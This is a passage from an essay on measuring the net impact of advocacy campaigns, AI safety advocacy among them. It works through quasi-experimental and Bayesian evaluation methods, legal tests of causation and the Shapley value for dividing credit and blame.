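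White thinks much of the leverage of committees like Fairshake comes from lawmakers' fear of them. A legislator might vote with the industry to avoid facing a well-funded opponent in the next election. Fairshake may have had this effect, which a count of the races decided by money would miss. An evaluator would need to look at how legislators voted and whether they had reason to fear such an opponent.

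Choosing hard fights can make advocacy look less effective than it is. Kalla and Broockman point out that donors may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt, and nothing to reliable supporters. Contributions could then be correlated with less support even if every one of them increased it. Likewise, an AI safety group that endorses only bills certain to pass will have a better record than one that works on bills in trouble, even though the second group may be doing far more good.

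### Comparing places and periods

When nobody can run a lottery, evaluators often compare a place that had a campaign with a place that didn't. Comparing them only afterwards would mix up the campaign's effect with differences that existed before it. A difference-in-differences study compares how much each place changed:

effect = (change in the campaign's state) − (change in the comparison state)

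Suppose legislators' support for an AI bill rises from 40% to 52% in a state with a campaign, and from 38% to 45% in a neighbouring state without one. The estimated effect of the campaign is 12 − 7 = 5 percentage points. This is correct if support would have risen by the same amount in both states without the campaign. That assumption is less plausible when advocates pick states where opinion is already moving their way.

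The estimate also goes wrong if the campaign affects the neighbouring state. Suppose the campaign adds 5 points at home but alarms opponents, who start campaigning next door before advocates can introduce a similar bill there. Support in the neighbouring state then rises by 1 point instead of 7, and the evaluator calculates an effect of 12 − 1 = 11 points. The campaign actually gained 5 points in one state and lost 6 in the other, so its total effect is −1 if the states matter equally. The evaluator has counted damage next door as extra success at home. If the campaign had inspired the neighbours instead, the estimate would have been too low.

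If no single state makes a good comparison, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several states without the campaign. They choose the weights so that the average closely tracks the campaign's state in the years before the campaign. A synthetic California might be 50% New York, 30% Washington and 20% Massachusetts. The gap between the real and synthetic states after the campaign starts is the estimated effect. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the analysis for each comparison state as if the campaign had happened there, and see how often a gap as large appears. With ten comparison states this is a weak test, because even if the campaign had no effect, its state would have the largest of the eleven gaps one time in eleven.

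California is hard to match with an average of other states because so many leading AI companies have their headquarters there. A rule that binds those companies may also change the products they sell everywhere, which would leave no unaffected states to average.

A national campaign leaves no unaffected group within the country for comparison, so evaluators can use an interrupted time series, which compares the country with its own past. They extend the trend from before the campaign and measure how far later results depart from it. This assumes that nothing else disturbed the trend at the same time. But people usually launch a safety campaign in response to an event, such as an accident or the release of a startling new model, that would have moved opinion by itself.

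When opponents need time to organise, the estimated effect also depends on when evaluators measure it. Suppose a campaign immediately raises support for a law by 6 points, and its opponents then reduce it by 2 points a month. An evaluator would find a gain of 4 points after one month but a loss of 4 points after five.

### Tracing a single case

Evaluators who want to know whether a particular bill would have passed without a particular campaign have no series of similar cases to average. They can instead use process tracing, which tests rival explanations of a single case against evidence about each step that led to the outcome. They work out what evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true, then look for it in drafts, emails, calendars and interviews.

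Clues vary in what they can prove. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, gives the example of a research organisation that may have influenced another institution's strategy. If it did, the strategy would almost certainly agree broadly with the organisation's report, so a lack of agreement would count heavily against the claim. Agreement would prove little, because many organisations may share the same view. Evaluators call this kind of clue a "hoop test". Long passages of identical text would be a "smoking gun", a clue that would be very surprising without the influence but might well be missing even if the influence was real.

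Bayes' rule turns such judgments into a probability. Suppose an evaluator starts out 30% confident that a campaign was necessary for a bill to pass. The evaluator then finds a memo in which legislative staff copied the campaign's draft text. The evaluator thinks the chance of finding such a memo was 0.6 if the campaign was necessary and 0.15 if it wasn't. The updated confidence, or posterior, is:

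(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.18 ÷ 0.285 ≈ 63%

To see why, imagine 1,000 cases like this one. The campaign was necessary in 300 of them, and 180 of those have a memo. It was unnecessary in the other 700, and 105 of those have a memo. So the campaign was necessary in 180 of the 285 cases with a memo, or 63%. If the evaluator had searched properly and found no memo, their confidence that the campaign was necessary should have fallen from 30% to about 17%.

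A critic could easily dispute the 0.15. Copied text is good evidence that the campaign influenced the bill, but weaker evidence that the bill needed the campaign to pass. A busy staffer who had already decided to write the bill might copy decent language from whoever offered it, so a critic might put the chance of finding the memo at 0.5 if the bill would have passed anyway.

| Chance of the memo if the campaign was necessary | Chance of the memo if it wasn't | Posterior |
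| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 26% |

In the last row, the memo slightly lowers confidence that the campaign was necessary. This is plausible because staff may be more likely to copy wording openly when a bill is already expected to pass and nobody will care where the wording came from.

The final probability also depends on the starting probability. With the original likelihoods, someone who began at 10% would end at 31%, and someone who began at 50% would end at 80%.

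Befani recommends working with ranges when people can't agree on single figures. Here, if the first likelihood is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.05 and 0.5, the posterior is between 26% and 84%. That range is too wide to settle the argument, but the two sides now know what they disagree about. They could check other bills to see how often staff copy text from groups whose help they didn't need. Befani also warns that evaluators who like a theory tend to set the second likelihood too low, because they forget other ways the evidence could have arisen.

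Several weak clues can add up to a strong case. Befani calculates that six clues, each with a 60% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 40% chance if it is false, raise confidence in the theory from 50% to 92%. This holds only if the clues are independent. If six staffers have discussed what happened and now tell the same story, their accounts may amount to little more than one clue, and political allies talk to each other a lot.

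Showing that a campaign was necessary for an outcome also doesn't show whether the campaign did more good than harm. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* states that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but can't estimate the net effect of an intervention. An evaluator could be 99% sure that a bill passed because of a campaign and have no idea whether the bill did good. Process tracing can still help evaluators investigate harms one at a time. If an industry group formed soon after the campaign, its founding documents may give the campaign as the reason, or they may show that the founders had already been planning the group for a year.

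In contribution analysis, a less demanding method, evaluators write down how an effort was supposed to work, check whether each expected step happened, consider other influences, and judge whether it is reasonable to say that the effort contributed. In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) complained that such approaches can give too little guidance on collecting and weighing evidence. They proposed supplementing them with the probabilities used in process tracing, and tried this on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

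A group can contribute at every step and still make no difference, as when six organisations lobby for a law that needed only five. Contribution analysis also starts from the advocates' own account of how they meant to help, so evaluators may never look for harms outside it. Evaluators could usefully add dark logic models, which public health researchers use to map how an intervention might cause harm.

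### Trained judgment and its critics

Some people who study politics think formal methods are mostly the wrong tools for evaluating advocacy. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt made the best-known argument for this view in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011. They called evaluating advocacy a craft that depends on "trained judgment", and compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst who pieces together a picture from official figures, trusted insiders and people known to be lying.

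Teles and Schmitt's main evidence is that similar campaigns can end very differently. American advocates of health care reform and of a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions both spent years building coalitions, winning over businesses and preparing detailed plans. Health care reform passed in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Tactics also tend to stop working once opponents learn to copy or counter them. Flooding Congress with phone calls was once a good way to show mass support, but it became nearly useless after everyone started doing it. The Michigan calls were effective, but Bergan suggested that legislators there rarely hear from constituents about most issues. That could change if every campaign bought calls.

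Teles and Schmitt are also suspicious of interim goals. A minor law can satisfy politicians that they have dealt with a problem, or exhaust the activists who won it, and an early victory can prompt opponents to mobilise. They advise funders to make many different bets and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, because successes can be reversed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, for example, looked like a triumph when it passed but was gradually undone. They also advise funders to judge advocates more than particular acts of advocacy, by asking whether an organisation can read events, adapt, and win the respect of people who know the field. They admit that these people's opinions are hard to rely on, since they judge rivals too harshly and friends too kindly.

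Professional evaluators replied that the field had already advanced. Devlin-Foltz agreed that evaluators can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but said they can still help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer pointed to a decade of new tools and case studies that the article hadn't cited. Lisa Ranghelli said her organisation was already judging groups of advocates together over five years, in 13 states, and checking their claims with policymakers and the media.

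Teles and Schmitt answered that the new tools still depended on judgment. One recommended "logic model" let evaluators choose freely from 43 components, so the choice rested on instinct however rigorous the chart looked. Teles and Schmitt also said that most of the tools concentrated on positive outcomes, such as greater public awareness, and paid too little attention to the forces that mobilise against a campaign. This second complaint is more serious for anyone worried about net harm, because an evaluator who records only progress can't find that a campaign did more harm than good.

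Teles and Schmitt later told Firetail, a consultancy, that advocates could use their article to resist unreasonable demands for proof (*A shield not a sword*). Teles compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. An advocate has to have a bullet ready, but success depends mostly on where the cylinder stops, so people "almost always overinterpret" political victories. He said he wasn't "a complete measurement nihilist" and wanted organisations to measure things that would help them improve. Schmitt hoped the article was no longer as provocative, because evaluators had absorbed some of its ideas.

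Judging a portfolio as a whole makes sense when a failed grant loses only the money, but failed advocacy can also do harm. Suppose a funder makes ten grants, one of which produces 30 units of good while the other nine achieve none of their goals. If the funder counts the nine as zeros, the portfolio looks like a success. But if one of them provoked a backlash that did 40 units of harm, the true total is −10. The backlash may also have hurt the other grantees, in which case the funder could mistake the effects of one bad campaign for unrelated failures. Long horizons are also a problem, because advocates who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't wait twenty for a verdict.

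Judgment is also hard for outsiders to check, particularly when the evaluator has spent years getting close to the people being evaluated. Structured expert judgment, in which evaluators ask several experts for explicit probabilities and combine them by a fixed procedure, makes checking somewhat easier. Befani names three such procedures. In Cooke's method, the experts don't confer and a formula combines their answers. In the Sheffield method they discuss the question together, and the Delphi method allows limited, controlled exchange. Discussion can bring out facts that only one expert knows, but it can also let a confident person sway the rest.

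Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Nobody will ever know whether a bill would have passed without a campaign, so experts can build a track record only on related questions, such as whether a committee will hear a bill this session or whether an industry group will start a new lobbying fund within a year. Before paying for a campaign, a funder could ask experts to forecast those outcomes with and without it, and later score the forecasts for the option it chose.

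## How courts decide who caused a harm

Like evaluators, courts have to judge what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe, and they have been doing it for much longer. Judges and legal scholars have developed tests of causation, rules for cases with missing proof, and limits on how far responsibility extends. Some of their hardest cases resemble a campaign in which several groups lobbied for the same law.

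### The but-for test and the two fires

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's wrongful act, which is called the but-for test. This is the same with-and-without comparison, applied to one harm instead of everything of value. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), a woman had died after a nurse practitioner failed to notice that clots were blocking the arteries of her lungs. An expert for the defence testified that the clots were so long-standing that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome. The jury found that the nurse was negligent but that the negligence had not caused the death. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court let the verdict stand.

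The but-for test fails when an outcome is overdetermined. In the classic example, two carelessly started fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would have burned without either one of them, so neither fire passes the test, and the two people who started them both escape liability. Similarly, none of the six organisations that lobbied for a law passes the test if any five would have been enough. The Massachusetts court called overdetermined cases "exceedingly rare", but Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, deny that they are rare. In politics they must be fairly common, since many laws pass with votes to spare.

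Some lawyers try to save the test by describing the harm in more detail. They say the house burned down in a fire with two sources, and that exact event needed both. Wright and Puppe reply that adding detail can turn anything into a cause. If the description of an injury mentions the victim's hat, the hat becomes a cause of the injury. Evaluators of advocacy could easily make the same mistake. A group that got one clause reworded was necessary for a law with exactly that wording, but much the same law might have passed without the group.

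### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a broader test, building on work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, applies it roughly as follows:

1. Identify the harm and the wrongful part of the defendant's conduct.
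2. Find a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm. The set can leave out other things that also existed.
3. Remove the defendant's act from the set. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the act was a cause.

For the first fire, the set includes that fire, oxygen, fuel along the way, no downpour, and a house still standing when the fire arrives, but not the second fire. Those conditions were enough to destroy the house, but would not have been enough without the first fire, so the first fire was a cause. A matching set shows that the second fire was a cause too. The last step excludes irrelevant facts, such as a pink ribbon worn by the person who started a fire, because the set is sufficient without them.

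If the first fire burns the house down an hour before the second arrives, only the first is a cause, because any set of conditions sufficient for the second fire to burn the house down must include a house still standing. Lawyers say the first fire pre-empted the second. Similarly, if one group provokes a backlash just before another group would have, the second group did not cause it, however reckless its plans were.

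The NESS test also works when no single contribution was enough. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from 1904, 26 mill owners each put a small amount of foul matter into a creek, and the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. The court held that all of them had caused the injury. If any twenty mills would have been enough to cause it, then each mill belongs to a set of twenty that would not have been sufficient without it.

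| Situation | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under the NESS test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two sufficient fires arrive together | Neither | Both |
| One fire burns the house before the other arrives | Neither | The first |
| 26 mills pollute a creek, and any 20 would be enough | None | All 26 |
| Six groups lobby for a law, and any five would be enough | None | All six |

Wright and Ingeborg Puppe, a German criminal lawyer who independently developed a similar test, disagree about very unequal contributions. Suppose a motion needs 20 votes, and one shareholder casts 20 in favour while another casts 10. Wright counts the smaller shareholder as a cause, because the larger one cast "at least 10" votes, and those plus the smaller one's 10 are enough to pass the motion. Puppe does not, because the larger shareholder's votes were enough alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's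 *Causation in the Law*, courts always hold the large contributor liable in such cases but treat small contributors inconsistently. An advocacy group that annoyed a few legislators while a huge industry campaign was killing a bill is in the smaller shareholder's position.

Wright also says that information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and counted it in the decision's favour. So a senator who read a group's briefing and gave it some weight supported the bill partly because of the briefing, even if she would have supported it anyway. This test is easy to meet, and the campaign in the process-tracing example, whose draft text staff copied, would probably meet it.

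In *Causation and the Law* (2001), the philosopher Richard Fumerton and the legal scholar Ken Kress raise two objections to the NESS test. They argue that it assumes a deterministic world, in which some set of conditions guarantees each outcome. They also think it risks circularity when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose someone swallows a poison with no antidote and is beheaded before it takes effect. The poison guaranteed her death but didn't kill her. To exclude the poison as a cause, Wright requires every step of the causal process to have actually happened, and Fumerton and Kress doubt that anyone can explain this requirement without relying on the idea of causation. Wright replies that the test still applies in a world that is only partly undetermined. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* (2021), he reported that academics generally accept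 the test and that courts increasingly do once they know about it.

Even if the circularity objection is right, people can usually tell which fire arrived first. The NESS test's assumption of determinism is a more practical problem in politics, because nobody can list conditions that guarantee a senator's vote. Applying the test to lobbying therefore requires judging why the senator voted that way.

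### The decline of the "substantial factor" test

Many American courts used to deal with multiple causes by asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) traces the phrase to an article by Jeremiah Smith, who thought it arbitrary to excuse wrongdoers from the improbable consequences of their acts. Smith proposed it as a new way to decide how far responsibility extends, and did not object to the but-for test of causation. The American Law Institute then put the phrase into its Restatements, influential summaries of American law, and used it both for cases like the two fires and to exclude trivial causes. Courts came to apply it whenever a harm had several causes. One critic quoted by Weigand compared it to a Rorschach blot because it sometimes made causation easier to prove and sometimes harder.

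The Third Restatement (2010) dropped the phrase "substantial factor". Its general rule is the but-for test. If several acts occur, and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others, it treats each as a cause. Its comments also count acts that were sufficient only in combination, as the NESS test does. Weigand thinks this makes liability too easy to establish, while Wright and Puppe object that the rule is narrower than the comments.

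In *Doull*, the Massachusetts court followed the Third Restatement and stopped using "substantial factor" even for cases like the two fires. Creedon and Gazda (2021), in *Goodbye Substantial Contributing Factor*, note an exception for harm from toxic substances, where a victim often can't show which exposures were necessary. (Weigand represented the defendants in *Doull*, and Creedon and Gazda filed a brief for an association of defence lawyers.)

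Reports on advocacy often contain similar phrases. Someone who writes that a campaign "played a significant role" in passing a law may mean that the law would have failed without it, or only that the campaign was one of many contributors. A funder who assumes the stronger meaning could badly overestimate what the campaign added.

### When nobody can prove who did it

Sometimes a court knows that a defendant may have caused the harm, but nobody can prove that the defendant did. Wright and Puppe describe the special rules for these cases as a search for rough or second-best justice.

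In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California considered a case in which two hunters had both fired at a quail and in the direction of Charles Summers. A pellet from one of their guns hit him in the eye, but nobody could show whose. If the chance was 50% for each hunter, Summers couldn't prove that either was more likely than not to have injured him. The court ruled that because both had been negligent, each was liable for the whole damage unless he could prove that he hadn't caused it.

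The Supreme Court of California went further in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiffs blamed their cancers on DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but they couldn't identify which company had made the pills. The court let them recover damages from makers in proportion to each maker's market share. A company with 10% of the market would pay about 10% of the damages in every case, which over many cases should roughly equal the damage its own pills did. The dissent objected that the plaintiffs had sued only five of about two hundred makers, and that a company might have to pay even when it very probably hadn't caused the plaintiff's injury.

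British judges faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard claims from workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had triggered the disease, so the judges held that an employer was liable if it had materially increased the risk. In *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament soon changed that rule, and the UK Supreme Court later explained that each responsible employer is now liable for the full damages.

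In loss-of-a-chance cases, the doctor's identity is known, but it is unclear whether better care would have saved the patient. The House of Lords narrowly refused to award damages for a lost chance in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed them in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), where a doctor had failed to diagnose stomach cancer. The jury found that the patient had a 37.5% chance of survival when the doctor was first negligent. Under the ordinary rule, his family would have received nothing for his death, because he would probably have died anyway. The court instead treated the lost chance as an injury in itself and upheld an award of 37.5% of $875,000, or $328,125. It limited the decision to medical malpractice.

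Damages for a lost chance work like the expected values in the earlier campaign example, which a funder needs to decide whether to support a campaign. The rule in *Summers* would be much less suitable, because holding each of two groups responsible for the whole of a harm counts it twice. The court shifted the burden of proof partly because both hunters had acted wrongly, which is seldom true of advocates. Its other reason, that defendants usually know more than the victim about what happened, applies better to advocates, who know what they said in private meetings.

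### Many small contributions

In *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that every case of Covid-19 that had occurred by the time of a national restriction was an equally effective cause of it. Many businesses had insurance against losses caused by an infectious disease within a certain distance, often 25 miles. Insurers argued that the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the local cases. The court rejected this defence and compared the cases to twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. The judges were interpreting insurance contracts and did not set this rule for every kind of lawsuit.

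Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked a German court to make the power company RWE pay a little under half a percent of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake that might flood it. The amount was in line with RWE's estimated share of the world's industrial emissions. In *Lliuya v RWE* (2025), the Higher Regional Court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe such a share. But it dismissed the claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at only about 1%, so it did not have to determine how much RWE had contributed to the danger.

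A backlash against AI safety can also have many small causes, such as open letters, interviews and draft bills. Each could be a cause under the reasoning in *Arch*, even if the backlash would have happened without it. Dividing the blame as Lliuya proposed would be harder. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount whoever emits it, but the effects of open letters have no common unit, and some letters may have calmed the opposition.

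### Limits on responsibility

Courts don't hold people liable for every harm they cause. Fumerton and Kress imagine a man who throws a stone and knocks out a bird, which falls into a smokestack and catches fire. The bird wakes, flies off and drops dead into a fireworks factory. The explosion shakes a flowerpot off a windowsill ten blocks away, and the pot lands on someone's head. Throwing the stone was a cause of the injury, but a court probably wouldn't hold the man liable because he couldn't have foreseen it. In Massachusetts, for example, people are liable for negligence only if the harm falls within the foreseeable risk that made their conduct negligent.

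Suppose advocates draft a bill requiring safety tests, and legislators rewrite it so that only the largest companies can afford to comply. The advocates could hardly call this unforeseeable, because legislators often rewrite bills and large companies lobby for such changes. It is also foreseeable that a warning about AI might inspire someone to start a competing AI company, at least to people who know that earlier warnings drew talented people into the field. Foreseeability is a good test of whether the advocates made a reasonable decision, but it can't settle whether they did net harm, because even an unforeseeable harm makes the world worse.

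A later person's free choice can also relieve the original actor of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later person must act voluntarily, independently of any motive the defendant supplied, and with great culpability, which usually means intending the harm, so carelessness isn't enough. Legislators who damage a bill through an honest mistake would therefore not relieve its drafters of responsibility, but legislators who knowingly ruin it as a favour to a donor might. The competitor acted independently of the warning if they had already decided to start the company and only quoted the warning to investors, but not if they started it because of the warning.

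This rule makes sense for assigning blame, since a deliberate wrongdoer should usually pay before someone who was merely careless. Using it to estimate a campaign's effects would be a serious mistake, because almost everything advocacy achieves, good or bad, depends on the free choices of legislators, executives and voters. Advocates who take credit for good bills that legislators freely pass can't ignore the harm from bad ones.

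The standard of proof causes a different problem. In most civil cases, a plaintiff who shows that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm normally recovers in full, and otherwise gets nothing. Suppose a campaign certainly did 9 units of good, and there is a 40% probability that it caused each of three 10-unit harms. An evaluator who applied the courtroom standard would ignore all three harms and report +9. But the expected harm is 3 × 0.4 × 10 = 12, so the expected total is −3. Courts may have good reasons not to take people's money on a 40% probability, but a funder choosing between campaigns should weight each harm by its probability.

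### Why causing harm doesn't settle the sign

A lawsuit starts with a particular harm and an allegedly wrongful act, and advocacy often involves neither. Publishing a warning or proposing a bill is usually lawful, and its effects may be spread over millions of people, many of whom benefit. A court can decide whether one of them was wrongfully injured without adding up the effects on all the others.

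Courts subtract some benefits from damages, but only within narrow limits. Under the traditional American rule, in the Second Restatement, a benefit counts only if it is to the same interest that the defendant harmed, and only as far as is fair. Suppose a company carelessly floods a farm, ruining crops worth 10 units but leaving silt that makes the land worth 4 units more. A court might subtract the value of the silt and award the farmer 6. If the flood also fills a neighbour's dry reservoir, worth 20 units, the farmer is still owed 6, even though the flood's benefits exceed its harms by 14 units.

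An act can cause a harm and still leave the victim better off. In an example Wright and Puppe mention, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's canteen. A second enemy, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst. The second enemy caused the death, but if the poison would have killed the traveller sooner, emptying the canteen prolonged the traveller's life. An advocacy group could likewise be a cause of all the harm done by a clumsy AI law and still have done net good, if that law took the place of a worse one. Wright and Puppe also note that courts sometimes limit liability when the injury would almost certainly have occurred anyway through something for which nobody was responsible.

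### Whether causation comes in degrees

Wright accepts that one person can contribute more to a harm than another, but not that one cause can be more of a cause than another. On this view, an act is a cause only if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, and words like "substantial" confuse that factual question with the question of who should pay. The Third Restatement's notes similarly state that "there are no degrees of factual cause."

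In "Partial Liability" (2017), the philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues that defendants should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to the loss. If damages are meant to make people correct what they did, it seems unfair to charge someone for the whole loss when they contributed only part of it. Some existing law seems to fit this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts sometimes consider the strength of the causal connection when dividing liability, and causal contribution can "peter out" over time and distance.

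The two views may lead to the same payments. If one lobby delivered 40 votes for a harmful law and another delivered 20, Wright could accept a two-to-one split as a fair division of responsibility, while Kaiserman could see it as a measure of how much each had caused. The views differ when part of the harm has a cause that is no one's fault. If a law did 6 units of harm, but only because a recession made its effects unexpectedly bad, a believer in partial liability might charge the lobbies for less than 6, but someone who thinks causation is all or nothing needs a separate reason to reduce the payments.

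Degrees of causation are hard to measure when every contribution was necessary. If a safe opens only when two people turn their keys, it is hard to see how one person contributed more than the other, even if one key is much bigger. If we assign the recession a share of the blame, perhaps we should also assign one to the legislature's voting rules, and everyone's share shrinks as we include more background conditions. Kaiserman's view fits ordinary judgments better in the case of the votes, but it needs a principled way to decide what counts as a contributor.

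How we assign responsibility also affects what people do. Lando's *But-for Causation with Multiple Injurers* shows that the but-for test can leave everyone with too little reason to be careful. Suppose two groups can each avoid provoking a backlash by spending 2 units on consultation, and the harm is 10 units whether one or both are reckless. If both are reckless, neither made a difference, so neither is liable. A group that becomes careful on its own spends 2 units and prevents nothing. Both may therefore stay reckless, although together they could prevent 10 units of harm by spending 4. Lando finds that the NESS test removes this problem, and that the Shapley value, an average of each actor's possible contributions, also removes it when the actors act simultaneously or without knowing what the others have done.

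## Sharing credit and blame with the Shapley value

When six groups lobby for a law that needed only five, comparing the world with and without each group gives each an impact of zero. The NESS test counts all six as causes but doesn't divide the credit among them. The Shapley value divides it by giving each actor its average marginal contribution over every order in which the actors could have joined. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, describes it as a way to evaluate a player's prospects before a game is played. Others have since used it to divide profits, costs and legal damages, and some people think altruists should use it to decide where to give money.

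### How the formula works

A coalition S is any set of the actors. Its value, v(S), is the good or harm its members would have done if no other actors had taken part.

Suppose a think tank drafts an AI law, lobbyists press legislators to pass it, and a petition group collects signatures. Together they get a law worth 15 units of good. The drafters and lobbyists alone would have got one worth 12, and the drafters and petitioners alone a weaker one worth 6. Every other coalition has a value of zero, because a law needs both a draft and someone to push for it.

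Three groups can join in six different orders. The table shows how much each group adds at the moment it joins.

| Order of joining | Drafters add | Lobbyists add | Petitioners add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafters, lobbyists, petitioners | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Drafters, petitioners, lobbyists | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Lobbyists, drafters, petitioners | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Lobbyists, petitioners, drafters | 15 | 0 | 0 |
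| Petitioners, drafters, lobbyists | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Petitioners, lobbyists, drafters | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 5 | 2 |

In the second row, the petitioners join the drafters and raise the total from 0 to 6, and the lobbyists then raise it to 15. The averages add up to 15, the value of the law. The with-and-without differences of 15, 9 and 3 add up to 27.

For any number of actors n, the share of actor i is:

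φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every coalition S that leaves out i, including the empty one, and |S| is its number of members. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. With three actors, this fraction is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if it contains only one of them. The drafters' share is therefore (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 12) + (1/6 × 6) + (1/3 × 15) = 8, as in the table.

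This formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of all the actors together.
- Symmetry: two actors who would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Additivity: an actor's share of two projects combined is the sum of its shares of each.
- Null player: an actor who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Shapley's own list, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, has only three conditions because his version of efficiency already covers the null player. Simpler rules break at least one of the conditions. Equal division gives credit to bystanders who added nothing. If each actor is credited with the difference between the outcomes with and without it, the credits don't add up to the total. Crediting each actor with what it added when it actually joined would treat identical actors differently.

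Additivity is mathematically convenient, but fairness doesn't obviously require it. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, therefore prefer a justification by the economist H. Peyton Young. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and added only the condition that an actor's share must not fall if circumstances change and none of its marginal contributions fall.

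### The case for replacing counterfactual impact

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argued that altruists should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. The joint project needs both of them, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15 by joining it, compared with 10 for funding a separate project. If both maximise counterfactual impact, they may choose the joint project and do 15 units of good when they could have done 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value leads them to fund the separate projects.

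Counterfactual impact can also be zero for everyone who contributed to an outcome. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither made a difference to whether the world got it, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Sempere applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it to the public, and the first release does all 10 million units of damage. If any one of them had held back, the other nine would still have released it, so each person's counterfactual harm is zero. The Shapley value splits the harm equally because their roles are identical, which makes each responsible for 1 million units.

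The Shapley value also removes any reward for waiting. Suppose a government builds vaccination clinics that few people use, and a charity then sends out reminders that fill them. The charity might claim credit for all the additional vaccinations because the clinics were already there. If the reminders had come first, the government could have claimed all the credit instead. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so each gets half the credit.

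### Does maximising shares maximise the total?

Sempere also claimed that if every actor maximises its Shapley value per dollar, the total good per dollar will be as high as possible. In the informal proof, each dollar is a separate actor, and the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get their money first. The proof fails because a dollar that adds nothing to the result can still get a share of the credit.

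The post's example of job applicants shows how choosing by Shapley value can lead to a worse outcome. An organisation has one vacancy, and filling it is worth 100 units. With six qualified applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is 85.71 and each applicant's is 2.38. (Sempere wrote of seven applicants, but the published figures are for six.) The example gives the applicants no alternative to applying, but real applicants usually have one. A critic asked what would happen if each applicant could instead earn money and donate it, doing 2 units of good. If they choose by Shapley value, all six apply, because 2.38 is more than 2, and the total is 100. If only one had applied and the other five had donated, the total would have been 110. The sixth applicant adds nothing by applying and 2 units by donating, so the with-and-without comparison leads to the better choice.

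The same thing happens with the three vaccine teams described earlier, where the third team cost more than it added. All three together had a net value of 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, which is better than the zero it would get by staying out. The third team therefore joins, even though this lowers the total net value. Having teams compare 1/3 with their best alternative instead of with zero helps only if each team's cost leaves out what the money could have done elsewhere.

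Engineers have studied this question formally because they need to program robots and sensors to choose tasks without central control. Marden and Roughgarden, in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation*, compared rewarding each agent with its Shapley value and rewarding it with the difference it makes. They showed that the best arrangement is always stable when agents are rewarded for the difference they make, meaning that no agent would gain by switching tasks alone, but may not be stable under the Shapley rule.

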